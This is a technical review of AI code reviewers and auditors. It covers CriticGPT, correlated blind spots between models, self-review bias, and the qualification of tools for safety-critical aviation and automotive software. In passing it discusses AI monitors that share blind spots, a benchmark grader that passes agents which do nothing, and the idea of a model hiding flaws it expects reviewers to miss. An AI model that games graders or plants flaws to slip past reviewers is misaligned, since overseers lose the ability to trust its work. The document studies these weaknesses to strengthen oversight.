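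Takerngsaksiri and colleagues identified 263 pairs of changes in which the later one fixed a mistake in an agent's earlier one. These pairs could provide a start, since they are roughly the kind of material that BugScope and KNighter learn from. But the agents wrote that code between December 2024 and July 2025. If old mistakes become rarer in newer models as quickly as boilerplate became rarer in Opus 4.8, examples of AI mistakes will need replacing much more often than examples of human ones.

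## AI reviewers tested on AI-written code

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT on thousands of bugs that people had planted in code written by ChatGPT. A search found no published test in which an auditor learns a bug pattern from a few labelled examples and then looks for it in AI-written code, so CriticGPT is the closest substitute. Later studies have followed AI reviewers in everyday use and examined whether models overlook the same mistakes.

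### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, which works badly if the raters overlook mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT to help the raters. CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes suspicious passages and comments on each one.

Contractors edited ChatGPT's Python answers to add subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, including their own description, and recorded whether each one mentioned the planted bug.

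A second model learned to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted CriticGPT so that its critiques scored higher with that model. In use, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses one by its predicted score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it quotes.

One sample question asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer contained a check roughly like this:

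```python
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access denied")
```

The path `/safedir_old/passwords` also starts with those characters, so it passes the check. Like the guard in `share`, the check exists but is too weak. CriticGPT identified this flaw and suggested a better check, though it overstated the severity of other issues in the same function.

### Planted bugs and natural bugs

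McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already noticed. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs.

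The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. They made fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the libraries the code used. They were OpenAI's usual contractors, so specialists might have done better.

The natural bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find, since somebody had already caught each of them. Results on these bugs can't show how well CriticGPT finds natural mistakes that people overlook. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures describe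 different groups, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, produced critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems.

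The version of CriticGPT without the search procedure also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on planted ones. So even when a model writes all the code, bugs invented by people may not represent the model's own mistakes well. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs instead.

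### Thousands of training examples or a few in a prompt

Examples in a prompt affect only the model's answers to that prompt, and a user can remove any that mislead it. Training on examples changes the model's weights, so it affects every later review and makes a false report much harder to trace to a particular example.

Training needs far more data. Judging by the token counts in McAleese and colleagues' paper, about 7,300 of the training answers came with a human description of a bug. The bugs were of many types, so CriticGPT was learning to criticise code in general rather than to spot one pattern.

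An example in a prompt shows the model a right answer, but CriticGPT's training also rewarded or penalised the model's own critiques. This could discourage it from inventing problems, which a labelled bug alone would not do. BugScope has a limited version of this feedback, because its model revises its guidelines after misclassifying an example.

There is some evidence that the planted bugs mattered. Critics that learned only from unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to match the number of planted bugs that CriticGPT caught without its search procedure. But the researchers suspect that planted bugs helped largely by making the ratings more reliable, because contractors agreed more about critiques when they knew what the bug was. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CriticGPT learned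 particular patterns from the buggy code, and it provides little evidence about what can be learned from two or three examples.

### A reviewer in everyday use

CriticGPT read short, isolated answers, and OpenAI later judged it unsuitable for practical use. The company's next reviewer, part of its Codex coding agent, can search the whole repository and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these abilities let GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

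OpenAI traded some recall for precision because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right.

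The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The comments on Codex's code may have been less accurate or less important, or people may care less about improving code they didn't write. OpenAI gives no counts, so it is unclear how precise these percentages are.

A more controlled test used bugs in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code when it had less reasoning time.

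Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so shared blind spots could explain the gap. Codex may also fix its obvious mistakes before submitting a change, which would leave harder ones for any reviewer. The test set can't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out every bug that the earlier reviewer missed. If successive OpenAI models share blind spots, the bugs in those blind spots are the ones most likely to be absent. Trębacz and colleagues still conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code, based on how often its comments lead to changes.

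Studies from 2026 also separate AI-written from human-written changes, but they measure how much review each kind gets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research, about 80% of changes without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Reviewers seem to spend longer on the AI-written code they do review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

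Often the only recorded check on AI-written code is a review by another AI system. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular repositories. Only 16% had any recorded human review, and another 23% had reviews only from agents. Some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment.

### When two reviewers miss the same bug

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the bugs that got past the first, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second misses half of the bugs that got past the first, together they miss 10%. If they always miss the same bugs, the second review finds nothing new and together they still miss 20%.

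If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the bugs and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this is 12%, three times the 4% for independent reviewers.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides data for this calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean, ten of them Python code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed the works without seeing the original request. The table shows how many of the 150 errors each reviewer found in its first run.

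| | GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude found** | 35 | 21 |
| **Claude missed** | 29 | 65 |

Of the 150 errors, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 (94 × 86 / 150) if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31. If two reviewers each missed 20% of bugs with that correlation, about 9% of bugs would be missed by both.

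*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that adding a correlated reviewer barely reduces the share of missed errors, but this is true only when the correlation is close to perfect. In Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two sessions of Claude found 64. Part of the gain came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 works for which all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and a review from each model together found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

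As with the agreement among agents in PROBE, this correlation may arise partly because some bugs are harder for everyone. If two reviewers always catch 50 easy bugs and each independently misses 40% of 50 hard ones, each misses 20 of the 100 and both miss 8, twice as many as the simple calculation predicts. The correlation is 0.25, not far below Song's figure, even though only the difficulty of the bugs links the reviewers' misses.

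Song's repeated runs suggest that the choice of model also affects which errors are found. Of the errors that either of two Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. The figure was 46% for a Claude session paired with GPT-5.4 and 37% for one paired with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these percentages also depend on how many errors each model finds.

The figures are rough for other reasons too. A program decided whether a comment matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Most of Claude's first-run reviews were in English while the error descriptions were in Korean, so the program may have missed some correct findings. Only a third of the works were code, and Song doesn't report the overlap for code separately.

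### Do models make the same mistakes?

Larger studies of shared errors mostly use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies.

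*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend in 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers, on a measure that adjusts for each model's accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. These models are old, so the result shows a tendency but doesn't measure how similar today's best models are.

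A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test is also different from an overlooked bug. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models may agree on them without having learned the same false rule. Code offers better evidence because researchers can run several programs written for the same task and check whether they fail on the same inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by LLMs fail independently, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming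 language or prompt style.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers independently wrote the same missile-interception program and made overlapping mistakes. It ran 48 versions written by coding agents on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

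Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake in all three programming languages. A reviewer with the same misconception would presumably approve the code, but neither study tested reviewers.

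### Does a model go easy on its own code?

A model might approve its own faulty code because it favours its own work, or because it repeats the mistake it made when writing it. It can repeat the mistake even if it doesn't know who wrote the code, and other models that make similar errors can miss the bug too.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. If both models gave the same wrong answer, it counted as right, so each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Goel and colleagues tested judges that decided whether free-form answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, answers from models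 similar to the judge got higher scores even after controlling for accuracy.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that strong models prefer their own answers largely because those answers are better. Harmful favouritism remained mainly on tasks that the judging model itself did badly, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it. If this holds for code review, a model's approval of its own code is least trustworthy on the tasks where it makes the most mistakes.

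Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested self-review on code directly in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's drafts. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and its prompt didn't identify the writer. It had to submit either the original draft or a corrected one, and the researchers ran the submission on hidden tests.

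| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

A model that is much too lenient with its own code should fix fewer of its own failures than another model does. GPT-5.5 did fix fewer of its own failures than Claude did, but Claude was also the stronger programmer on these problems. The two models did equally well on Claude's failing drafts, though ten drafts are too few to reveal a modest difference. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working solutions, which made its review harmful overall. In one case, it replaced a working method with one that failed.

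The fixes may also exaggerate how many bugs the reviewers found. In one of the cases that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude had only removed formatting marks that stopped the program from running. They don't report how common such fixes were.

AI reviewers can be too lenient or too harsh. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* and found that even the best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the incorrect programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that find faults in correct code. Asking a model to explain its verdict and propose a fix can make this worse.

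### Could labelled examples expose shared blind spots?

Examples might help a reviewer catch the geometry mistake. A user could provide one program that wrongly uses the circle through three points and a corrected version that finds the smallest circle containing them. A useful near-identical clean example would use the circle through the points only after checking that the triangle is acute, since the two circles are then the same. The examples would supply a fact that the reviewer might not apply unprompted, whichever model had written the code.

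Suppose two reviewers miss the same 20 of 100 bugs, of which eight involve this mistake and seven involve another pattern. If one reviewer learns from examples to catch the eight, 12 bugs still get past both. If both reviewers learn equally well from those examples, 12 still get past both, and their errors are as correlated as they were at the start. If the second reviewer learns the other pattern instead, only five get past both. The number of bugs that both miss matters more than the correlation, so giving each reviewer different examples could be more useful than giving both the same ones, at least when there is room for only a few.

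However, somebody has to find the first example, and reviewers who all miss the same kind of bug can't find it by checking each other. Ron and colleagues found the geometry mistake by comparing the programs' outputs with those of a trusted version. Users' complaints and failed tests can also reveal such bugs.

It is also unclear whether an example in a prompt would change a model's judgement enough. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the style of the prompt did little to make models' failures independent, but they were studying how models write code, and a change of style doesn't give a model a fact it lacks. Goel and colleagues say it is an open problem to make a model less similar to others without harming its abilities, though teaching a reviewer one pattern is a more modest goal.

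None of these studies tests whether labelled examples reduce the number of bugs that two models both miss. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* lists experiments with examples, but most of them concern writing better code, not auditing it. One tested whether models misuse a programming interface less often after being shown a correct use of it.

A direct test could take bugs that users or failed tests revealed in AI-written code, group them by pattern, and set aside one or two from each group as teaching examples. The model that wrote the code and a model from another company would then review the remaining bugs, along with similar correct code. Each would do this with no examples, with a one-sentence description of the pattern, and with labelled examples. In each condition, the researchers would count the false reports and the bugs that both models missed. Bugs discovered by an AI reviewer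 would be a poor choice because they would leave out those that AI reviewers all miss, which the test is meant to measure.

Such a test would cover only accidental mistakes, and a model that hid flaws on purpose could choose ones it expected reviewers to miss.

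## What safety-critical tooling demands of an auditor

When reviewers all miss the same bug, the consequences depend on what the code is for. Safety-critical tooling is software for building, testing or monitoring systems whose failure can cause serious harm, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. Examples include the compiler that translates a braking system's source code and the program that runs its tests.

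A tool can do damage by putting an error into the product, as when a code generator writes `u < 0` where the design calls for `u <= 0`, or by failing to reveal one, as when a checker passes `share`. An AI auditor that only reports bugs can't introduce any, but it can overlook them. Overlooked bugs do no new harm if another check catches them, but they become dangerous when engineers trust the auditor enough to drop the other checks.

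### A grader that rewards doing nothing

Software that evaluates AI systems can overlook failures too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests how well AI agents handle customers' requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. But τ-bench also counted an empty reply to these requests as a success. An agent that always returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

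A simplified grader with this fault might look like this:

```python
def passed(expected_bookings, final_bookings):
    return final_bookings == expected_bookings
```

When a request is impossible, the expected bookings are the same as the original ones, so an agent that does nothing passes. The flaw is subtle because it breaks an unstated requirement that a pass should reflect some understanding of the ticket rules. A corrected version that also requires the agent to explain its refusal would make a good clean example. An auditor would still have to look at the task data to learn that some requests are impossible.

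τ-bench is not safety-critical, but a test of whether an agent avoids dangerous actions could have the same fault. It would then give a perfect score to an agent that crashed on start-up.

### How much confidence a tool needs

In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to meet one of the standard's objectives without checking its output. Qualification means producing evidence that the tool is dependable for that use. The aim, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes from DO-178C, is for the tool to provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

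The evidence required depends on the software level and on what a faulty tool could do. The table shows the tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, in EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017). EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts this scheme as one way to comply with its rules.

| Possible effect of a faulty tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
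| Puts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Misses an error, and engineers have dropped other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Misses an error, but the other checks remain | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains the difference between the last two rows by describing verification as a series of filters. A checker for coding rules automates one filter and leaves the others in place. A company needs stronger evidence if it argues that its tool is thorough enough to make another filter unnecessary.

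An AI auditor that engineers run after completing every required check replaces none of those checks, so it should need no qualification. If it replaced one of them, it would need qualification at TQL-5. The company would then have to write down what it needs the auditor to do, review whether those requirements are complete enough, and test the auditor in the environment where engineers will use it.

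If the company also wanted to skip some tests of level A software because the auditor had found no unsafe divisions, the tool would need to be qualified to TQL-4. The company would have to describe everything the tool does, detail its architecture and verify that it meets the description. These requirements suit a conventional checker much better than a language model. In a 2026 paper on AI in aviation, EASA notes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, and that model updates can affect them.

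Updates are a problem even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the formal verification tool of that name, warns that the tool may need requalification after each release that changes its capabilities. An AI auditor can change whenever its vendor updates the model, and BugScope writes new instructions for each bug pattern it learns. A company would probably have to freeze the model, the prompts and the learned instructions, then assess the effects of any change.

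Carmakers follow ISO 26262, whose eighth part covers tools. Engineers first decide whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected. If it could, they rate their confidence that they would prevent or detect the malfunction. High confidence gives the tool confidence level TCL1, medium confidence gives TCL2 and anything less gives TCL3. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains that a TCL1 tool requires no qualification. The contents of ISO's *Road vehicles* list several routes to qualification, including experience from use, an evaluation of how the tool was developed, and validation of the tool.

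The same AI auditor could therefore be classified as TCL1 while reviews and tests catch whatever it misses, and as TCL3 once the company stops doing them.

Neither scheme is built around a pass mark for recall, but a company replacing a check would presumably need to know what share of bugs its auditor misses. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, the auditor would have to find every bug in a representative set of about 300. A perfect score on BugScope's 33 test cases would show, with the same confidence, only that recall was above about 91%. For AI-written code, a representative set would also have to include mistakes AI systems make.

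### Official guidance on AI

Most official guidance on AI concerns AI that runs in the finished vehicle or aircraft. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), an AI safety specification also known as ISO/PAS 8800, states that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. According to Omnex's *Automotive standards update* (2026), a third edition of ISO 26262 is due in the second quarter of 2028, and the gaps its committees need to address include the validation of machine learning.

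In aviation, the latest proposed version of EASA's concept paper on AI extends to operations where there may be no human user present. ARP6983, a planned industry guideline, is meant for AI in aerospace systems up to level C, according to Aerospace Innovations' *AI in aviation the future is now*. There appears to be no official guidance on when an AI auditor may replace another check, so the general rules for tools apply.

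Older EASA guidance that is directly relevant to `share` lists division by zero among the errors that designers should foresee. For levels A and B, it recommends considering run-time protection, because static analysis or probabilistic methods alone may not be appropriate. Engineers who followed this advice might make `share` handle zero safely even if an auditor had found that no caller could pass it.

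### AI-written code for cars

In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written code at AUMOVIO, a supplier of car electronics. Models wrote 822 C and C++ functions for which the company already had production versions. The researchers counted rule violations with simple checkers that search the code's text for patterns.

In C, the best model averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules per function and the engineers averaged 2.45, but this difference doesn't show that the model's code was safer. Engineers often leave out a null check because a caller has already made it, and the checkers, which couldn't see the caller, counted this as a violation. The models added checks everywhere, which improved their scores but can take up scarce memory and complicate timing analysis. In C++, where the rules depended less on such checks, the engineers averaged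 0.84 violations and the best model 1.25.

The models also had an advantage because their prompts contained the rules behind the checkers, with conforming and non-conforming examples. The engineers had written their code before the company introduced the assistant. The researchers didn't test the models without the rules, so the results don't show whether the examples helped. They also report no compilation or test results.

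These checkers would be a poor source of labelled examples, because an auditor that learned from their results might conclude that any function without its own null check is buggy.

Other automotive studies are older or narrower. Umer tested models including ChatGPT and Gemini in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025). According to Zinovyeva and colleagues' summary, none produced code that complied by default with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical systems. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a system that represents AI-generated behaviour as a chain of events and uses an ordinary program to check that chain against formal rules. In one test scenario, a car accelerated despite detecting a pedestrian. However, a language model also translates the written safety guidelines into those rules,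 so a bad translation could let dangerous behaviour through.

There appears to be no comparable study of AI-written aerospace or medical code. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) comes close, but its models write requirements for airborne software, not the software itself.

At AUMOVIO, developers could run the checks themselves instead of relying on the AI agent. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check is unreliable if the agent can skip it. Independent verification is an old principle in this field, and DO-178C requires more of it at higher software levels. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a separate AI verifier may still share the failure modes of the system that wrote the code.

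### When bugs are rare

Well-tested software should contain few bugs, so an auditor's false alarms matter more. Across six projects, BugScope examined 1,800 seeds and made 80 correct reports and 24 false ones. If those 80 were the only buggy seeds, it wrongly flagged 24 of the other 1,720, or about 1.4%.

Suppose that only one seed in 1,000 is buggy and that the auditor finds 88% of the bugs, which was BugScope's recall on its separate benchmark. Among 100,000 seeds, 100 are buggy and 99,900 are not. The auditor reports 88 real bugs and about 1,400 false ones, so its precision is only about 6%. In general,

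precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of seeds that are buggy, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of non-buggy seeds that the auditor flags.

This assumes that each report concerns a different seed and that both error rates carry over to the new code. The recall is especially uncertain because Guo and colleagues couldn't measure it on the six projects. The false-alarm rate also varied by type of bug, from about 0.7% for division by zero to 2.8% for memory leaks. The division-by-zero rate and BugScope's benchmark recall of 75% on those bugs would give a precision of 10%. Safety-critical code might also produce more false alarms than the six projects did if it often relies on checks made elsewhere, as AUMOVIO's does.

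If engineers added a filter before anyone acted on the reports, it would have to improve on BugScope's 1.4%, which already includes the effect of its validator. To raise precision from 6% to 50%, the filter would have to be about 16 times as likely to keep a real report as a false one. In a sample, KNighter's filter kept all seven real reports and 22 of the 72 false ones. At those rates, it would raise precision only to about 17%.

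A second analysis that kept 95% of real reports and 10% of false ones would raise precision to about 37%. A third, equally accurate analysis would raise it to 85% if its errors were independent of the second's, but models often make the same mistakes.

Proof-of-concept tests can be more convincing, because an auditor who supplies an input that crashes the program leaves little to dispute. The input has to enter through the program's normal interface, though, because calling `share(10, 0)` directly will fail even if no real caller can pass zero. Some real bugs are hard to trigger because they depend on timing or special hardware, so a company that ignored every report without a working test would miss them.

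The main problem with false alarms is therefore the time it takes to dismiss them. At 15 minutes each, 1,400 would take 350 hours, which might be acceptable for an aircraft. But no filter can recover the 12 bugs that the auditor never reported.

### Audits, tests and proofs

Those 12 bugs remain after engineers have fixed everything in the auditor's reports. If the auditor ran again and found nothing, that would be some evidence that the code had few bugs of the patterns it looked for. The strength of that evidence would depend on the auditor's recall for this code, which is usually unknown. Many auditors believe that bugs cluster, and if they do, the 88 bugs found the first time would not be reassuring.

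Testing has a similar limit. Engineers often measure coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. Calling `share` with `u` set to −1 and then to 2 runs every line and takes both branches, but never tries zero. Tests can also be too weak to expose a wrong program. KernelBench compares AI-written routines for graphics processors with trusted versions on generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs varied too little, which inflated the proportion of routines judged correct by 31 percentage points. ReLU, a common routine, turns every negative number into zero, so tests that use only negative inputs can't distinguish it from a routine that always returns zero.

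A formal proof can cover every input. For `share`, an engineer could write a contract requiring callers to pass a `u` greater than zero. A proof tool would check that the division is safe under this contract and that every caller obeys it. The caller that first checks `members > 0` would pass, but a caller without that check would need another reason why zero is impossible. Because of Rice's theorem, no tool can settle every such question automatically, so engineers may have to add more contracts or simplify the code.

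| Method | What it can establish | What it needs as a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Example-driven audit | That a particular bug exists, once somebody confirms the report | Labelled examples or a description of the bug pattern |
| Testing | That the program gives the right or wrong result on the inputs tried | The expected result for each input, or a trusted version to compare with |
| Formal proof | That a stated property holds for all inputs covered by the assumptions | A precise statement of the property and the assumptions |

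A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that the division in `share` never fails won't show that dividing 10 among three people leaves one unit over, even if the design requires `share` to distribute the whole total. The proof may also apply only to the source code, and the compiler could still introduce an error. Military Embedded Systems notes that using proof in place of unit tests on the compiled program needs more justification.

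Engineers therefore combine methods. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes software for drones. Its developers measured test coverage to the level B standard and used ESBMC to verify critical safety properties.

Proof tools can have bugs too, and NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* observes that such tools have rarely gone through qualification. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated having the complex tool write out its proof as a certificate, which a separate program checks. Engineers could then try to qualify the checker instead of the tool that found the proof.

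This approach might suit AI auditors better than qualifying a language model. A model could propose the contracts and write the proof, and nobody would have to trust its judgement that the proof was valid. Engineers would still have to check that the contracts specified the intended behaviour, since a model could make the proof easy by choosing too weak a property.

Audits remain useful alongside proofs because they can reveal requirements that nobody thought to write down. Once an auditor finds the bug in `share`, engineers can add a test for zero and a contract for `u`. The proof tool can then check every caller, including any the auditor never examined.
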